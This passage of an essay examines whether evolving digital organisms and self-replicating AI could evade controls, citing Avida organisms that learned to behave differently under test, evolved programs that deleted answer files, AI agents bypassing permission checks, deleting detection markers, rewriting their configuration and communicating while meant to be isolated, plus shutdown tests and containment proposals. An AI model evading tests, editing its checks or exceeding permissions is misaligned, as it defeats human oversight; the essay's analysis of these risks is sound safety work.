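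Suppose that in the example, the survivors of each round can leave only 1.5 copies each, perhaps because people have limited the available memory and processor time. The evaders' share still rises to 93% after three rounds, as before, but their number falls from 100 to about 42, and the whole population falls to about 46. Each evader leaves an average of 0.75 copies per round, so the lineage will almost certainly die out within thirty rounds unless a better evader appears first. An imperfect control can therefore succeed if it keeps even the best evaders from replacing themselves. The three authors' warning applies fully to populations that can regrow freely.

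For evasion to evolve, mutation must also be able to produce it. Suppose two controls work in unrelated ways, and one copy in 10,000 can evade each. If evading one doesn't help a copy evade the other, only one copy in 100 million can evade both, and a population of a million has a 99% chance of containing no such copy. *Coexist or eliminate?* makes a similar argument for treating gut bacteria with mixtures of antibodies, because a bacterium would need several mutations at once to escape them all. *Resistance potentiators* calls antibiotic resistance inevitable, but says that combining drugs makes it emerge less often. If people apply the two controls one after the other, and the population has time to regrow in between, it may overcome each in turn.

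Rotating controls can still help in some circumstances. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* recommends switching between antibiotics in sequence, so that bacteria face a new challenge before they have fully adapted to the last. But this reasoning needs testing. *Emerging pathogen evolution* reports that some antibiotic strategies expected to limit resistance have made it worse.

### The organisms that stopped replicating during a test

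The clearest case of evasion among digital organisms happened by accident. Lehman and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Charles Ofria was using Avida to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. Organisms can adapt by evolving code that tolerates mutations, but they also earn processor speed by performing tasks, which makes them replicate faster and hides the effect of the sturdier code. Ofria therefore tried to stop them from evolving to replicate any faster.

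Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster there than its parent, the system eliminated it; otherwise, it stayed in the population. "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," Ofria told the science writer Carl Zimmer (2005), whose article in *Discover* compares the experiment to antibiotic resistance.

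Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually traced the rise to the numbers Avida gives its organisms as inputs for their tasks. These varied in the main environment, but the test environment supplied the same ones every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They appeared not to replicate in the test, so the system kept them, and in the main population they replicated faster than their parents.

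Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one, so the organisms could not tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms used the random inputs to perform a task only part of the time. An organism that performed it half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test and surviving. The test therefore removed about half of these organisms, but this loss happened once, while the benefit of faster replication compounded. If the benefit were 10% per generation, the survivors' descendants would make up for the loss within eight generations.

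The remedy that finally worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent and immediately eliminate any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors, so one lucky test could no longer protect a lineage.

The organisms had evaded the rule that Ofria added for deciding which of them could stay, but they ran inside Avida's simulated computer the whole time and responded only to numbers it had given them. Ofria could still stop the run, read their code and delete them. For an organism to escape, its code would have to run or be copied outside the simulation.

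The case weakens Boudry and Friederich's suspicion that explaining selfish AI by deception is circular, because Avida's organisms had no selfish motives to hide. Variants that happened to behave differently under test survived, and after enough rounds the population looked as if it were deceiving Ofria. But this depended on faster replicators having an advantage outside the test, where they competed for space in the main population. A language model that only its developer can copy gets no such advantage from passing a test dishonestly, unless the developer then copies it more.

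### A wall is not an antibiotic

The analogy with antibiotics fits deletion better than it fits a sandbox. An antibiotic kills bacteria that can't resist it, but a Tierran program that can't leave its simulated computer is at no disadvantage, because its neighbours can't leave either and they all reproduce inside. A sandbox therefore does not by itself select for programs that are better at escaping it.

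*Coexist or eliminate?* contrasts antibiotics with antibodies that block a bacterium's harmful activities without necessarily killing it. Because bacteria can survive with these activities blocked, they are under less pressure to evolve resistance, though some can still evade the antibodies. Similarly, limiting what a program can do should select for evasion less strongly than deleting programs, provided that the limit doesn't much reduce how many copies the program leaves.

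Selection for escape can still begin in several ways. People might delete any program that seems to be probing the sandbox, which would favour programs that probe less visibly. If a few copies escaped and could reproduce outside, selection would favour whatever had helped them escape. A flaw in the sandbox software might also help programs reproduce while they are still inside.

Evolution readily exploits flaws of that last kind, as Lehman and colleagues' collection shows. In one project, researchers limited how much processor time evolved programs could use, and programs evolved that used none because they slept forever. Another experiment scored programs on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and to the rest of the population. At a student competition in 1997, an evolved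 player of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board won by making its first move enormously far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

Deleting the files came closest to a breach of confinement, because the program changed something outside itself. But it could do so only because nobody had removed its permission to delete files. Tierra's organisms would need a flaw in the interpreter to do anything similar, and even then selection would preserve the exploit only if it helped them reproduce. A mutant that overwrote the interpreter's memory might well crash it, killing itself and everything else in the soup.

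### How small chances add up

Escape doesn't have to evolve, though, because with enough opportunities it could happen by luck. If there are 1,000 independent chances of an escape, each with a probability of 0.1%, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

To bring that below 1%, people would have to reduce each chance to about 0.001%. This calculation involves no inheritance or selection, so it also applies to programs that don't evolve. Selection would increase the risk further if the programs that came closest to escaping also left more offspring, since the chance of escape would then rise over time.

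The assumption of independence matters here. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that an interpreter has a flaw its organisms could exploit, and that any such flaw would let them out on every run. Then a thousand runs carry the same total risk as one, because they all use the same interpreter. A real system probably falls between these cases. Its interpreter either has a particular flaw or doesn't, but triggering the flaw might take a rare sequence of instructions, which is more likely to appear with more organisms and longer runs.

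### What the record of confinement is worth

No organism is known to have left Tierra or Avida. Ray wrote that Tierra's organisms "can not escape" because they run on a virtual machine, and that explanation is stronger evidence than decades without a known escape. Even 3,000 independent runs without an escape would rule out, with 95% confidence, only escape probabilities above about 0.1% per run. At 0.1%, the next thousand runs would have a 63% chance of at least one escape. The record also doesn't include a serious attack, since the security review of Network Tierra ended before anyone had tried to break into a working system.

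There is even less evidence about evolution in richer surroundings. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that simulated environments for evolving robots are nearly always closed worlds that contain only what the task requires. A robot in an enclosure with bare walls has nothing of value to damage. When researchers move an evolved robot into the real world, they typically build a similarly bare setting and supervise it closely. These experiments have therefore been safe largely because so little was within the robots' reach. Lehman expects people will eventually want evolved systems to work in open settings among humans, where this protection disappears.

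METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents used outside such experiments had been communicating with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. Those agents were not an evolving population, because they were not leaving descendants that inherited their differences and reproduced at different rates. The incident is evidence that barriers between capable agents can fail, but not that selection made them fail.

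### Can a sealed population stay safe?

Even a barrier that never fails might not keep the programs behind it safe. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. By isolation they mean that no new information about human values reaches the agents. Confinement doesn't guarantee isolation in this sense, because people can keep correcting a population in a locked sandbox. Confinement isn't necessary for it either, since an agent on the public internet is isolated if nothing it encounters there corrects it.

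Their model represents human standards as an ideal probability distribution over everything an agent might write, π\*, and the agents' actual behaviour in round *t* as another, *P*ₜ. It measures the loss of safety by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

*D*(π\* ‖ *P*ₜ) = Σ π\*(*z*) log[π\*(*z*)/*P*ₜ(*z*)]

Here *z* is a possible output. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows when outputs that are likely under the ideal distribution become rare in practice.

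In each round, the agents generate a set of *N* texts, and each agent is retrained on that set alone. A type of safe response that has probability *p* is missing from the set with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if the agents write 10,000 texts and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a refusal of a certain unusual request, there is a 37% chance that the set contains no such refusal. Wang and colleagues assume that when a type of response and everything similar to it are missing, it tends to become less likely in the next round. This makes it more likely to be missing again, so rare kinds of safe behaviour gradually disappear.

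The result is therefore less absolute than its wording suggests. The general theorem behind it, the data processing inequality, shows that an isolated system can't gain information about human standards, but not that it must lose any. A system that copied itself exactly would keep all of it. The loss follows from the assumption about missing responses, and only once some safe behaviour has become rare. Wang and colleagues call the decline inevitable in their summary, but in their formal conclusion they write only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves in that direction.

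They also ran two small isolated systems for 20 rounds, using the language model Qwen3-8B. One retrained the model, and the other let agents accumulate shared memories. Both became easier to manipulate into harmful answers and less accurate on a test of truthfulness. In the retrained system, the average harmfulness of responses to these attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Since both systems were isolated, the experiment doesn't show how much human correction would have helped. Their examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, are weaker evidence because they treat it as a closed system, although one of the exchanges they analyse began with a user's post urging AIs to overthrow humanity.

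None of this involves selection for evasion. The agents in the model forget what their training no longer reinforces, and no variant gains by getting past a barrier. The result also doesn't favour opening the sandbox, because people can send corrections in without letting programs out. Wang and colleagues propose having an outside checker or human reviewers remove unsafe texts before retraining, and restoring an earlier version of the agents if they drift too far. Restoring a saved version requires a copy that the agents can't change and a reliable way to measure the drift, but no new information about human values.

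The checker could run into Ofria's problem, however. Any kinds of unsafe text it misses will remain in the training set, and the agents will produce more of them in the next round. A human reviewer who looked only at the rejected texts would see rejections fall and might conclude that the agents were becoming safer. To check this, the reviewer would also have to examine a random sample of the texts that passed.

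## What a release could lead to, and what should be required first

Both sides of the AI debate expect that an evolving program would be very hard to remove if it began reproducing on other people's computers. Boudry compares anyone who tried to remove it to the sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe and then has two brooms. Müller and colleagues make the same point with antibiotics. The two sides disagree about how much harm a permanent population of such programs would do, and each relies on comparisons that only partly fit.

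### An arms race without a winner

Boudry mainly compares feral AI to computer viruses. A hacker who writes a new virus has a temporary advantage because defenders don't recognise it yet, but they update their software long before the virus has reached every computer. This has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and Boudry expects feral AI to follow the same course, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones.

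The history of malware is reassuring, but only about contests in which people devise both the attacks and the defences. Once defenders recognise a virus, it usually stays recognisable until somebody writes a better one. A lineage that improved its own copies could become hard to recognise again without a human author. Defenders could work faster too, since language models can also write patches, but a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it.

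Boudry says the forecast would fail in one case, a "fast takeoff" in which a rogue AI with a slight advantage improves itself so quickly that it wins before anyone can respond. He considers this very implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

Parasites usually run short of hosts before they can wipe them out, as the 45-instruction parasites did in Tierra. Hosts are less protected if the parasite can also live on something else. The chytrid fungus has helped to wipe out dozens of amphibian species, partly because it survives on others that tolerate it. The survival of the host species is also a low standard for safety. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people without bringing humanity close to extinction.

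Boudry acknowledges an exception, the large animals that human hunters exterminated in the late Pleistocene. He answers that those animals could not compete with people, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This is a good reason to keep capable AI on the defending side, but the forecast then depends on what defenders have ready when the release happens.

### Oxygen as a precedent

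Müller and colleagues give the example of cyanobacteria, whose oxygen changed the chemistry of the whole planet in the Great Oxidation Event. *Evolutionary plasticity of cyanobacteria under persistent anoxia* dates the event to about 2.4 billion years ago. The oxygen was a waste product that poisoned other organisms. The cyanobacteria needed nothing from those organisms, so they could keep spreading as the others died.

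A digital equivalent would be a by-product that builds up in a shared resource. Candidates include electricity use, fake accounts and network traffic, which made Ray's network of Tierras too expensive. People can measure all of these and cut them off, though doing so has drawbacks. Programs could do something closer to changing the atmosphere only if they controlled factories or power stations, so Ray's advice to restrict an evolving program's peripherals still matters.

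The same rise in oxygen also made complex life possible, according to *Prokaryotic Molecular Defense Mechanisms and Their Potential Applications in Cancer Biology*. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* adds that older kinds of organisms have survived past upheavals, some by moving into the guts of animals, and expresses hope that people would keep a niche too. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so perhaps they could be persuaded to mine the outer planets. This hope is modest, and the article also warns that many early Cambrian animals left no descendants.

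Cyanobacteria show that a simple replicator can change a planet irreversibly. We can't infer from them how likely such a change is, because they are famous for having caused one, and countless other lineages spread without doing so.

### The dispute over the "Wuhan moment"

The April article warned that evolvable AI was close to a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry calls this overblown because AI has no ancestry like that of the virus that caused COVID-19. By his account, the virus came from a lineage that had been under selection for spreading among bats and other animals for hundreds of millions of years. Even if it leaked from a laboratory, it was only a few mutations away from a virus that was already spreading in the wild.

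In their reply, Müller and colleagues accept this account of the virus but say Boudry misread the comparison. The similarity they had in mind was that people already knew every conceivable route by which a new animal disease could reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

Boudry has reason to think a released AI would start at a disadvantage, but training can supply some of what the virus got from selection. A model that people have taught to break into computers does not need ancestors that learned to do it in the wild, though it would still have no record of keeping a lineage going against opposition. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs keep much of the temperament people bred into them, and suggested that feral AI would stay fairly docile too. It might at first, but Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much less cautious after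 only three rounds of ordinary work.

Müller and colleagues' reading of the comparison is harder to dispute, but it also establishes less. A government could know every route a disease might take and still not know which ones are worth closing, and closing them all would have meant restricting a great deal of farming, trade and research.

Another reader prompted Boudry to correct the essay, which had said that selection favoured virulence in the virus's ancestors. He changed this to transmissibility, because selection favours spreading, not harm as such. The longest-lived lineage of released programs might therefore be one that caused little trouble and that few people had a reason to look for.

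### What would decide whether a release could be undone

Suppose the number of copies of a released program multiplies by 1.5 every day, and defenders delete half of all copies daily once they notice it. The population then shrinks by a quarter each day, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If they notice after ten days, one original copy has become about 58, and clearing them takes about two weeks. If they notice after thirty days, there are about 190,000 copies, and clearing them takes about six weeks.

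Limited resources would make a delay in starting the clean-up matter much less. If the program could find room for only 1,000 copies, the clean-up would take at most about 24 days, however late it began. Adaptation could stop the clean-up from succeeding. If new variants reduced daily deletions from 50% to 30% of copies, the population would grow by 5% a day despite the deletions.

A fast-growing program with no computers to run on is therefore less worrying than a slower-growing one that can pay for its own. How fast a program adapts matters mainly relative to how fast defenders find new ways to delete its copies.

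Cleaning up after one release might not be enough. Harvard Gazette's *Containment buys time but…* (2006) reports an argument by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others that if one introduction of a dangerous pandemic flu strain is likely, several are likely. Containing the first outbreak would therefore probably delay a pandemic without preventing it. If each outbreak has a 90% chance of being contained, the chance of containing ten independent outbreaks is about 35%. Repeated releases are easier with software, because anyone who kept the files can release them again. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to repair the weakness that let the program spread.

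Deleting every copy may also leave a learned behavior behind. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a coding agent that gets past a permission check and saves the method as a reusable skill. Another model then trains on work done with that skill. Deleting the skill no longer removes the behavior, because the second model has learned it. Gong and colleagues would measure how many descendants a fault has reached, how far down the lineage it extends and how long it took to detect. They insist on counting untested descendants separately from those that passed a test, because a recall that treats the two alike will stop too early.

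### How far precaution goes

Müller and colleagues base their case for acting now on the 1992 Rio Declaration. The declaration states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Müller and colleagues also call for planning for the worst case, which goes further than the declaration.

Unlike planning for the worst case, a decision under the declaration still depends on what a measure costs and what it achieves. If a safeguard lowers the chance of losing 10,000 units by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth up to 10 units, even though the loss will probably never happen. Planning for the worst case sets no such limit on spending. It also can't settle whether to adopt a safeguard that has a terrible worst case of its own, such as a single authority over all AI reproduction, which a repressive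 government might run.

A better argument is that people may never be able to recapture an evolving population once they release it, while they can always postpone a release and go ahead later. This supports a ban on release, which Boudry favors, even for someone who thinks the danger is distant. It gives much less support to restricting closed experiments, which end when somebody stops the program.

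The April article closes with the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" just as Leo Szilard was thinking of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a fair warning against confident dismissals, but confident predictions of danger have also been wrong. Müller and colleagues ask for restraint in predicting when the threat will arrive.

### Keeping reproduction in one place

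Müller and colleagues want people to approve every step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself, supported by licences, staged releases and audits. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) work out a more concrete version for robots that evolve in the physical world. Each robot's genome is a digital specification. A program mutates one specification or mixes two, then printers and mechanical arms build the offspring from printed parts and a stock of batteries, motors and processors.

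Eiben and colleagues propose that robots should reproduce only in one or a few reproduction centres. A centre could inspect each specification before building it, limit the number of robots it builds in a day, test new robots before they leave and halt evolution with a kill switch. This would prevent robots that are harmless individually from multiplying until they are dangerous in numbers. The restriction would be most burdensome where evolving robots would be most useful, such as in mines, in damaged reactors and on other planets, because each site would need its own centre or a supply line from one.

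Eiben and colleagues expect evolution to put pressure on the arrangement. Robots might find another way to reproduce, though the researchers think this very unlikely and would guard against it by controlling the supply of an essential ingredient. More realistically, robots might stop reporting what they do, so each should carry a recorder like an aircraft's. People could also weaken the arrangement. A robot with big eyes or a pleasant voice might get extra energy from its keepers or make them reluctant to use the kill switch. Some people might come to see the robots as a form of life and object to the switch on moral grounds.

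A government can find and inspect a robot factory, but software can be copied without one. Large language models generally need expensive processors, so the companies that rent these out are well placed to control them, by refusing a customer or cutting off a program. The companies have less control over programs in trusted execution environments like those used for Spore.fun, which hide code from the machine's owner, and none over a small model on somebody's own computer. Central control is therefore feasible for large models in commercial data centres, but it gets weaker as capable models get smaller.

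### Controlling what descendants inherit

Müller and colleagues also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material. Reviewers would check the origin of each merged model and of each adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a model's behaviour. The aim is to stop harmful changes from accumulating, even if copying continues.

Gong and colleagues describe how a developer might do this with a self-improving agent. The agent may propose new skills but can't edit its security tests or extend its own permissions. Each proposed change first runs in an isolated copy. Someone other than the proposer decides whether to accept it, and a record links the accepted change to its source and to everything later built on it. The ban on editing tests would have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent from deleting the markers researchers used to catch invented results.

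The framework also includes a way to check whether selection increases risk. Suppose an agent proposes two changes, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. The average risk of the proposals is 20%. If the developer's scoring always picks the riskier change because it completes more tasks, selection adds 10 percentage points to that risk. A developer who kept only the winning change would see a risk of 30% but couldn't tell whether it came from the proposals or from selection.

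Research would become slower and more expensive, because somebody has to store and test the rejected changes too. Some inheritance would still go unrecorded. Gong and colleagues cite work in which a model passed on traits through data it had generated, although the traits were not visible in the data. A reviewer who read every line of such data might therefore miss them.

Managers can enforce all of this inside one company. Once a model is public, websites that host modified versions could require a pedigree before listing them, and careful customers could refuse models that lack one. Neither measure would affect a person who modifies a model at home and shares it privately.

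### Useful products that cannot reproduce

Ray's advice to neuter digital organisms before delivery has a close parallel in genetic engineering. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* (2024) explains that when people deliberately release engineered organisms, for instance to clean up pollution, the aim shifts from containing them to managing how long they persist. Proposals for such releases therefore often call for genetic limits on the organism's survival and spread.

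Built-in limits fail at some rate. According to *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms*, a guideline from the US National Institutes of Health treats fewer than one escapee in 100 million cells as acceptably safe, but that may not be enough as releases get larger. A litre of dense bacterial culture holds roughly a trillion cells, so a system that barely met the guideline would leave about 10,000 escapees per litre. The US National Academies advise developers to consider confinement early and to add a second method with fundamentally different weaknesses where one might fail.

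Software offers a stronger option, because the product often works without the program that evolved it. A company can evolve the shape of an antenna or a sorting routine in a sandbox and deliver only the result. The customer gets something that doesn't copy itself and won't mutate into something that does. This restricts most research very little, and the developer can do it without a regulator.

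The method works poorly for general-purpose AI. A language model's weights are inert data that the user's computer copies, so there is no reproductive part to remove. A model that can write software and operate a computer may also be able to write a program to copy itself. To deliver such a model without the capacity to replicate, a developer would have to restrict its permissions, and a user who had the weights could lift those restrictions.

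### Rana and Singh's thresholds

In their July 2026 letter, Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety reviews. Assessors would check for the letter's five properties, which range from self-copying to access to the outside. Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, the models that score behaviour, and deployment settings.

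Release would then depend on six conditions. Some are easier than others to enforce once the underlying model is public:

| Condition | What it would help prevent | Who could enforce it for a public model |
|---|---|---|
| No buying of cloud computing by the AI itself | Lineages that pay for their own growth | Cloud and payment companies |
| No unsupervised self-deployment | Copies that no person decided to start | Owners of the machines |
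| Signed and revocable variants | Altered or recalled versions that keep running | Only machines that check signatures |
| Sandboxed execution | Copying to other machines | Whoever runs the agent |
| Independent logs of high-risk actions | Spread that goes unnoticed | Services that the agent uses |
| Shutdown tests specified in advance | Release of agents that resist being stopped | The developer or an auditor, before publication |

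A signature here is a code that shows who approved a file and no longer matches if anybody alters the file. Revoking the signature stops the file only on computers that check whether the signature is still valid.

The shutdown tests have to include conditions unlike those the agent has met before, because an agent may stop on command in a familiar test and carry on elsewhere. Ofria's organisms in Avida stopped replicating when they received the inputs used in his test, so the shutdown tests should also be hard to recognise.

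Most of these thresholds are actually prohibitions. The letter gives no numbers and does not specify how many of the five properties a system must have, or how strongly, to trigger the controls. Nearly every commercial AI system faces some selection pressure and has some outside contact, so a low trigger would apply the controls to ordinary software, while a high one might apply them too late. Replication together with heritable change would be a sensible trigger, because without both there is no lineage to control.

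Spore.fun could not have run as designed under the first two conditions, which gives an idea of how they would restrict research. The researchers could still have studied much the same selection in a simulated market, or had a person approve each of the thirteen births, which would have taken very little time. Approving every birth would be harder in a population large and fast enough to evolve much.

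### When one test is not enough

A system that keeps producing new things can pass any test and later produce something the test didn't cover. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of open-ended AI, which requires that what the AI produces be both novel and learnable for an observer. The products are novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, there will always be later ones that are harder to predict, and learnable if studying more of the history improves the observer's predictions.

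They write *R*ₜ(*A*) for the harm that the observer expects from a product *A*, given what the observer knows at time *t*. A certificate of safety fails over time if an earlier product *A*₁ and a later one *A*₂ satisfy

*R*ₜ(*A*₁) ≤ ε and *R*ₜ(*A*₂) > ε

where ε is the greatest acceptable risk. Novelty alone doesn't make this happen, since a new product can be surprising and harmless. But it means that a good result for *A*₁ tells the observer little about *A*₂.

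OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that acts on its users' computers, is not an evolving population, but two of its agents changed their behaviour in ways that a test on the day of installation would have missed. When one agent's working memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask before acting. It began deleting its user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

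Sheth and colleagues therefore want evaluation to continue for as long as the system runs, in a sandbox while the methods are immature. They also suggest a budget for complexity or novelty, which would limit how far each product can differ from the last so that reviewers can keep up. Most of the effort would go into reviewing. FunSearch, a system that discovers algorithms, needed about a million iterations to find one useful rule for packing objects into bins. At a minute each, a person would take about eight working years to review them all. If an automatic monitor passed on only one in a thousand, the review would take about 17 hours, but safety would then depend on what the monitor missed.

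They argue that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. That is plausible if the capacity to review stays fixed. But better monitoring could improve safety without slowing anything down, so the triangle is a reason both to invest in oversight and to accept slower research.

Some researchers hope that groups of agents will regulate themselves through cooperation. Sheth and colleagues answer that coordination in a controlled setting is no evidence of safety elsewhere. Tierra supports their point, since its cooperating programs fell prey to a 27-instruction cheater. Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. An auditor can inspect a company's system repeatedly, but has no access to copies that strangers have downloaded and kept modifying.

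### Rules in force in late 2026

Rana and Singh cite the European Union's 2024 AI Act and the 2023 risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They say that current frameworks focus on matters such as intended use, capability, human oversight and cybersecurity, and are not enough on their own to detect when a system has become a population of lasting, modifiable variants under selection.

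The preamble to the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves among the possible risks of the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce such risks. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and mentioning this risk doesn't provide a test for whether the copies are evolving. NIST's framework is voluntary. Among company policies, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an area for research, separate from the categories for which it set formal risk thresholds.

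Existing laws against unauthorised computer access cover part of the problem. A US jury convicted the student who released the 1988 worm under such a law, and releasing an evolving program onto strangers' machines would be illegal in many countries for the same reason. But these laws punish a person after the damage is done, and only if the police can find whoever was responsible. They also do not obviously apply to a population that rents its computers from willing owners, as Spore.fun's agents did.

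With a population like that, it may also be unclear who should answer for harm that appears many generations after the launch. Eiben and colleagues call this a responsibility gap. They favour requiring that investigators can trace a system's behaviour to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally, and they admit that robot evolution does not yet meet this standard. Before any release, a regulator could require the name of such a person and lineage records from the first generation on. For an openly copied model, the name would identify whoever launched the original population, but not the people who later changed its descendants.
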